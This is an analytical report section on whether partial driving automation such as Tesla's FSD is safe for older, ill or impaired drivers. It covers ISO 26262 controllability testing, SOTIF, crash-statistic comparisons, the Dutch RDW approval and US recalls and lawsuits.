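Errors also wouldn't be spread evenly across drivers. With one error in 1,000 trips, someone who makes 1,000 trips a year might tolerate being stopped once. But a system that infers impairment from eye movements, facial features or weaving could make the same mistake about the same person every morning. A sober driver with Parkinson's disease, for example, might have a still face and steer unevenly. A breath or touch sensor wouldn't confuse those signs with alcohol, but it also wouldn't detect a driver who was too ill or too tired to drive.

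IIHS sees an advantage in monitoring eye movements and driving behaviour more broadly, because they could reveal impairment from any cause. It plans to add impairment detection to the criteria for its top safety award by 2030. Such a system could give a useful early warning to a driver whose medication is wearing off. It could also prevent someone with a stable disability from using a car they drive safely, so the car's response should depend on the strength of the evidence. A high alcohol reading justifies preventing the trip, but an unusual blink or uneven steering justifies, at most, a question or a suggestion to stop.

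## How can a maker show that a system is safe for the people who will use it?

A maker could test a system with the kinds of people who will use it, including older and impaired drivers, and then publish crash records so that outsiders can check the result. None of the main industry standards seems to require such tests, and makers rarely publish enough data for outsiders to do this.

Safety assurance is the engineering term for the evidence and argument that a product is acceptably safe as it will actually be used. For partial automation, the hard part is accounting for the driver. Designers rely on the driver to correct the car's mistakes, so any claim that the car is safe includes a claim about what the driver can do.

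### Rating how hard a failure is to control

Carmakers use ISO 26262, an international standard, to deal with faults in a car's electronics. Engineers imagine a failure, such as lane centering suddenly steering towards the next lane, and rate it on three scales. Severity is how badly it could hurt someone. Exposure is how often the car is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous. Controllability is how likely the driver, or someone else at risk, is to avoid the harm.

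Together, the ratings give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A, the least strict, to D, the strictest. Ellims and Monkhouse (2018), in *Agonising Over ASILs*, argue that controllability is the rating designers can do most about, since the speed of a crash largely determines its severity and people's driving habits determine exposure. For a failure that could kill someone in a common situation, such as motorway driving, the levels are:

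| Drivers who could avoid harm | Controllability class | Required level |
|---|---|---|
| 99% or more | C1 | B |
| 90% to 99% | C2 | C |
| Less than 90% | C3 | D |

Suppose 99% of typical drivers could hold the wheel against the steering fault. Engineers would rate the fault C1 and design to level B. If they instead considered drivers with weak arms or slow reactions, and 15% of those drivers couldn't hold the wheel, the rating would be C3 and the level D. At level D, random hardware faults must cause the failure less than once in 100 million hours of operation, and the maker has to follow stricter procedures for design and testing.

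The stricter level protects everyone by making the fault rarer, but an impaired driver who experiences the fault is in as much danger as before, because it is no easier to control.

But ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) lets engineers assume that the driver is fit to drive, so illness and tiredness don't change the rating. It also excludes unique electronic systems in special vehicles, such as those for drivers with disabilities. The standard still covers ordinary lane centering when a disabled person buys the car, but the rating is still based on a fit driver.

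How quickly drivers respond also depends on the kind of failure. Ellims and Monkhouse, who worked for a company that makes electric motors for car wheels, made a motor pull a test car to one side in 89 runs. Drivers mostly began to correct the steering within half a second, because people respond to a sudden pull almost by reflex, as they do to a gust of wind. Emergency braking can take more thought, and reaction times in earlier research ranged from 0.32 seconds to more than 4. Lane centering that smoothly follows an old white line into roadworks gives the driver no jolt, so a test with a sudden pull would be a poor guide to how quickly drivers would correct that failure.

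### How many drivers are enough?

To measure controllability, a maker can stage a failure in a simulator or on a test track and count how many drivers cope. If all of them do, this formula gives the lowest share of drivers in general who can plausibly cope, at 95% confidence:

lowest plausible share = 0.05^(1 ÷ number of drivers tested)

Even if all 20 drivers in a test succeed, the result can't rule out that only 86% of all drivers could cope. At that rate, 20 drivers chosen at random would still all succeed about 5% of the time.

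| Drivers tested, all of whom cope | What this shows at 95% confidence | Chance of a perfect score if 99% of drivers can cope |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | At least 86% can cope | 82% |
| 29 | At least 90% can cope | 75% |
| 299 | At least 99% can cope | 5% |

The last column shows why makers don't run the largest test. Even if 99% of drivers can cope, about three of the 299 tested will fail. If even one driver fails, showing that 90% can cope takes 46 drivers instead of 29.

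A European code of practice accepts 20 successes for class C2, although they don't quite show 90%. It treats the test for C1 as too much work, and engineers often use expert judgement to decide between the two classes.

These results apply only to the kind of driver in the sample. Suppose 99% of fit drivers can handle a failure but only 60% of drivers with early dementia can, and 5% of the system's users have early dementia. About 97% of all users could then handle it, which is within C2. But the 5% with dementia would account for about two-thirds of the people who couldn't. A random sample of 29 users would include nobody with early dementia 23% of the time, and a sample of healthy volunteers would always exclude them.

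A maker could solve this by testing each group separately. Testing 29 people from each of five groups would take 145 participants, which a large carmaker could afford. Existing takeover studies of impaired drivers are much smaller. Even if all seven impaired people in the Toronto test had handled every takeover safely, the result would show only that at least 65% of such drivers can do so.

Repeating the test with the same seven people wouldn't solve the problem. The sample would still be only seven people, and after the first failure they would expect another.

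### When nothing has broken

Ellims and Monkhouse cite a figure that vehicle defects played a part in 2% of accidents, and nearly all of those defects were in tyres or brakes. A driver assistance system can also be dangerous when it works as designed, for example if its camera can't detect a pedestrian in fog. The standard ISO 21448 covers these dangers under the name "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF).

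*Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs* (Van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Dutch research organisation TNO, explains a method in which engineers look for weaknesses in the design and the conditions that would expose them. In one example, a driver tries to switch on hands-free steering but presses the button next to it. The display does not show the mistake, so the driver lets go of the wheel and the car drifts into another vehicle. The weakness is the missing feedback, and the condition that exposes it is the driver pressing the wrong button.

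This method could help impaired drivers if engineers also checked whether they could see, hear and understand each signal.

ISO 21448 also covers foreseeable misuse, which can be direct or indirect. A driver who turns on a motorway system in a city misuses it directly, because this can make the system behave dangerously. A driver who stops paying attention misuses it indirectly, because inattention makes the system's mistakes harder to correct but doesn't cause them.

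Van der Ploeg and colleagues classify use by someone who cannot drive when necessary as abuse. They place abuse outside the standard because it is unpredictable and nobody has accurate statistics on it.

It is hard to defend a standard that leaves out drivers who are drunk or ill. A maker can't predict which drivers will be, but the figures on drunk driving and on drivers with Alzheimer's disease show that some will. Inattention is just as hard to predict in any one driver, yet the standard covers it. A driver who is nodding off may be inattentive at first and incapable a few seconds later, so a maker could study the inattention and ignore the more dangerous incapacity that follows. Popa (2026) reports in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* that a congressman has asked NHTSA whether Tesla's driver monitoring works.

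UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, requires a safety case. This is a written argument that breaks the claim "this vehicle is safe" into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. The standard is for vehicles that drive without human supervision, so it doesn't apply to driver assistance, but makers could use the same method. To claim that lane centering is safe for drivers over 75 on motorways, a maker would need to know:

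- how often the system makes a dangerous mistake on the roads these drivers use
- how many of those mistakes they notice and correct in time, both in the first week and after six months
- how serious the consequences are when they don't
- how often the same people crash when they steer for themselves

Only the second point calls for tests with impaired drivers. A maker could avoid these tests by assuming that the driver will supervise the system, so the argument's reliability depends on how well the assessor challenges it.

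### Is Tesla's system nine times safer?

Tesla claims that Full Self-Driving is up to nine times safer than human driving. Bryan Reimer of MIT told NPR that nobody outside the company can verify this because Tesla releases so little data. "Up to" also suggests that nine is the highest of several results.

As with Tesla's Autopilot figures, a fair comparison has to match the type of road, but several other things matter too:

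| What has to match | How a mismatch can make the system look safer |
|---|---|
| Type of road | People may use it more on motorways, where there are fewer crashes per mile |
| Age of the car | Newer cars crash less, and most have emergency braking whether or not they steer themselves |
| Driver | The comparison group may include more teenagers and other high-risk drivers |
| Definition of a crash | The maker may count only crashes that set off an airbag, while the comparison includes minor ones |
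| Takeovers before impact | If the driver grabs the wheel a second before the crash, the system may count as off |

These differences multiply. Suppose a system has no effect on safety, but its users are 1.3 times as safe as other drivers, and they use it in cars and on roads that are each 1.5 times as safe as average. If the maker also counts only a third of the crashes that the comparison data would count, the system will look 8.8 times as safe (1.3 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 3). These figures are invented, and Tesla may have corrected for some of the differences. But a large ratio isn't good evidence unless outsiders can check how it was calculated.

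Even a fair average crash rate could mislead an impaired driver, because it measures the car and its driver together. Suppose the system makes one dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles, and the average driver corrects 999 out of 1,000 of them. The average driver would then crash once every million miles. A driver who corrects only 990 out of 1,000 would crash once every 100,000 miles in the same car.

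To check Tesla's claim, outsiders would need to know how far its cars drove on each type of road with the system on and off, who was driving, and every crash that followed. American crash reports don't provide this. *On vehicle automation, federal regulators have some catching up to do* (Kidd, 2024) describes a 2021 NHTSA order that made carmakers report certain crashes if partial automation was in use within the previous 30 seconds. That window is long enough to include most last-second takeovers, but the reports included duplicates and unverified details. Carmakers had also withheld more than 80% of the crash descriptions for partial automation as confidential business information.

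A list of crashes also can't give a crash rate without the distance driven. In 2017, Kidd, a scientist at IIHS, asked NHTSA to build a database of cars with partial automation, which researchers could match with police reports and insurance claims. PARTS has since matched some equipment data with crashes, but its data don't show which systems were on.

### Approval in Europe

In Europe, a maker needs an authority's approval before it can sell a car with partial automation. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), sets out the usual rules. Makers must guard against foreseeable misuse and avoid misleading customers about what the system can do. The car must monitor the driver and stop if the driver doesn't respond to the warnings.

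The driver remains responsible for the car throughout, but the regulation defines disengagement as the system's detection of the driver's "current inability" to perceive, plan or decide safely and to intervene. The maker therefore has to treat incapacity as a foreseeable condition of use and design for it, even if the driver is legally at fault.

The protection is narrower than the definition suggests. Monitoring covers the driver's hands and gaze but, according to the regulation, can't directly detect a wandering mind. Makers must also allow for the driver's "potential reaction time", but the rule on controllability doesn't specify one for older or impaired people, so a maker could perhaps satisfy an authority using only the reaction times of healthy 40-year-olds.

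Another rule requires the maker to explain why a system is still safe if it can't detect one of its own limits. An authority could then ask about impaired drivers, for example whether a driver with cataracts would notice the resulting mistakes.

Tesla's system goes beyond the regulation, partly because drivers can take their hands off the wheel in towns as well as on motorways. Heise's *Tesla's FSD approved in the Netherlands* explains that the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved it under Article 39 of the EU's approval rules, an exception for technology the common rules don't yet cover. The applicant must show that the technology is at least as safe as the existing rules require.

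RDW approved Tesla's FSD Supervised in April 2026, after more than 18 months of study. *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes over 1,000 test runs by RDW and data from 1.8 million kilometres of driving in Europe. RDW's experts also checked Tesla's statistics, which compared test cars that had the system with recent Teslas that didn't. This comparison is much better than one with all human drivers because it removes most of the differences between cars.

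RDW says much of what makers submit is commercially sensitive, so the public can't judge the result. RDW hasn't published the ages or health of the people who drove the test cars. If they were mostly trained test drivers, they probably corrected more of the system's mistakes than an ordinary owner would.

RDW also points out that by June, nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres with the system in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". It doesn't define a relevant incident. Even with none in 24 million kilometres, the true rate could be as high as one every 8 million kilometres (at 95% confidence), and fatal crashes are much rarer than that in ordinary driving. The cars had covered only about 600 kilometres each on average. In the studies of complacency, drivers paid less attention after several weeks of use, so incidents could become more frequent after the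 first two months. RDW has asked Tesla to report every month instead of every year, which should help to detect such a change.

In its April statement, RDW called the system safer than other driver assistance systems because of its strict driver monitoring. In June, it called the system "at least as safe". It also warned that the European and American versions aren't comparable, so American crash figures can't show that the European version is safe.

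The Finnish transport agency, Traficom (2026), says that the system often makes safer decisions than a person, and doesn't dispute that it could reduce crashes. But it calls the driver's monitoring and intervention the main way of controlling risk. It is concerned that a driver whose hands are off the wheel may have to grab it while it is already turning, perhaps on an icy road. If fit drivers find that difficult, it will be harder still for someone with Parkinson's disease. Traficom was concerned with drivers in general, though, and didn't discuss age or illness.

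The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, asked more directly about people's limits in *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026). It asked how RDW had assessed overreliance and foreseeable misuse over days, weeks and months, and for evidence of a benefit beyond that of emergency braking and lane keeping, which European cars must already have. In *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026), ETSC objected that a committee meeting behind closed doors could extend one country's decision to the whole EU.

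The committee may vote on 15 December 2026, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026). Approval requires votes from 15 of the 27 member states, together containing 65% of the EU's population. *Tesla (NASDAQ* (Prior, 2026) reports that Italy's support in November brought the total to 12. *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software* (Stan, 2026) reports that the German transport minister favours a quick approval. However, a Reuters investigation found the safety evidence thinner than Tesla claims, according to The News International's *Tesla FSD Europe approval faces safety doubts* (2026).

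Tesla has made two useful changes in the meantime. In Europe, it now calls the system Tesla Assisted Driving, which is a much more accurate name. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that Tesla has also reduced how far the system can exceed the speed limit, from 50% to 10%. Where the limit is 50 km/h, the top speed falls from 75 to 55 km/h. A driver who takes 3 seconds to respond and then brakes at 7 m/s² would need about 63 metres to stop instead of 94.

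RDW holds the driver responsible and relies on monitoring to catch drivers who can't meet that responsibility. China may take a similar approach. In September 2025, its industry ministry published a draft mandatory standard for partial automation that would require cars to check the driver's hands and gaze. Under the draft, as under the UN regulation, designers have to expect that a driver may stop supervising.

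### Recalls and lawsuits in the United States

American makers certify their own cars, and NHTSA usually acts only after a problem appears. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars because NHTSA thought Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. Tesla added more alerts through a software update. The following April, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the update worked, partly because some cars that already had it had crashed.

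In the recall, NHTSA treated predictable misuse as a safety defect. On that reasoning, a maker can't defend a weak safeguard by pointing out that the driver broke the rules. The same should apply to sleepy or impaired drivers, although the recall was mainly about attention.

NHTSA is also investigating whether Full Self-Driving fails to warn drivers when glare or something else impairs its cameras. ETSC noted in April 2026 that the agency had escalated this investigation. If a driver has cataracts, glare could impair the cameras and the driver's vision at the same time. Suppose the cameras miss a hazard 1% of the time and the driver misses it 10% of the time. Both would miss it once in 1,000 times if their misses were unrelated, but once in 100 if glare made the driver miss every hazard the cameras missed.

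The NTSB treats incapacity as both the driver's fault and a design problem. It blamed the drunk driver in the Philadelphia BlueCruise crash, but it also called for standard performance requirements and more oversight of these systems, though it can't order recalls. The law against drunk driving didn't keep this driver off the road, so a better design might have saved lives regardless of who was to blame.

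In December 2025, California's motor vehicle department ruled on a case over Tesla's product names. It adopted a judge's finding that Tesla had marketed its driver assistance deceptively, and threatened to suspend the company's licence to sell cars. Tesla avoided the suspension by dropping the name Autopilot from its marketing in the state. The case didn't deal with incapacity, but it attributed customers' misunderstanding to the marketing rather than to the customers. This matters for people whose driving is declining, because they may choose a car for its name.

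In August 2025, a federal jury in the Benavides case found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal crash and the driver two-thirds responsible. In 2019, his Tesla was on Autopilot when it ran through a junction in Florida and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The driver had dropped his phone and was looking for it, with his foot on the accelerator. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages, and Tesla has appealed.

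The verdict doesn't settle what a maker owes to people with reduced capacity, because the driver was distracted, not ill or drunk. But the jury could find both the driver and the maker at fault. If the verdict is upheld, makers will have a strong financial reason to prepare for drivers who don't supervise the system.

### The makers' case

Makers can reasonably argue that they shouldn't be held responsible for every crash by an unfit driver. A person who drives after six drinks has made a choice, and the car's maker wasn't there to stop them. Makers also can't see their customers' medical records, and many people wouldn't want them to. If makers had to pay for all of these crashes, drivers might take less care, and makers would add the cost to the price of every car.

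But blame only prevents crashes if drivers can tell they are unfit to drive. Someone who has been drinking usually knows it, but someone in the early stages of dementia or glaucoma may not. For these drivers, a safeguard in the car could prevent crashes that the threat of a lawsuit can't.

The argument about access is stronger. Joan Spalding, for example, may be safer with her Tesla steering. If regulators approved only systems that every impaired driver could supervise, they might keep useful technology from people who have a weak arm or a slow foot but can watch the road well. A ban based on a diagnosis would also be unfair to the many people with that diagnosis who drive safely. Separate tests for each group would avoid both problems by showing who can and can't use a system safely. Makers that advertise to people with declining abilities have a particular duty to run these tests.

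Delaying a system that prevents crashes can also lead to deaths, but how many depends on how many cars have it. Traficom counts about 6,500 cars in Finland that could use Tesla's system, or 0.24% of the country's passenger cars. If those cars crash as often as the average passenger car and the system halved their crashes, it would have prevented about 0.12% of crashes involving passenger cars during a year's delay.

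An early approval is also harder to reverse than a late one. Traficom says that if the EU authorises Tesla's exemption, the European Commission must adapt its rules to let every maker use the same technology, and that this will take about two years. Many more cars could then have any weakness in how the system treats impaired drivers.

Tests with impaired drivers needn't cause much delay, because a maker could run them alongside its other tests. RDW studied Tesla's system for more than 18 months, which was probably long enough to put 145 older and impaired people in a simulator and count how many noticed when the car made a mistake.
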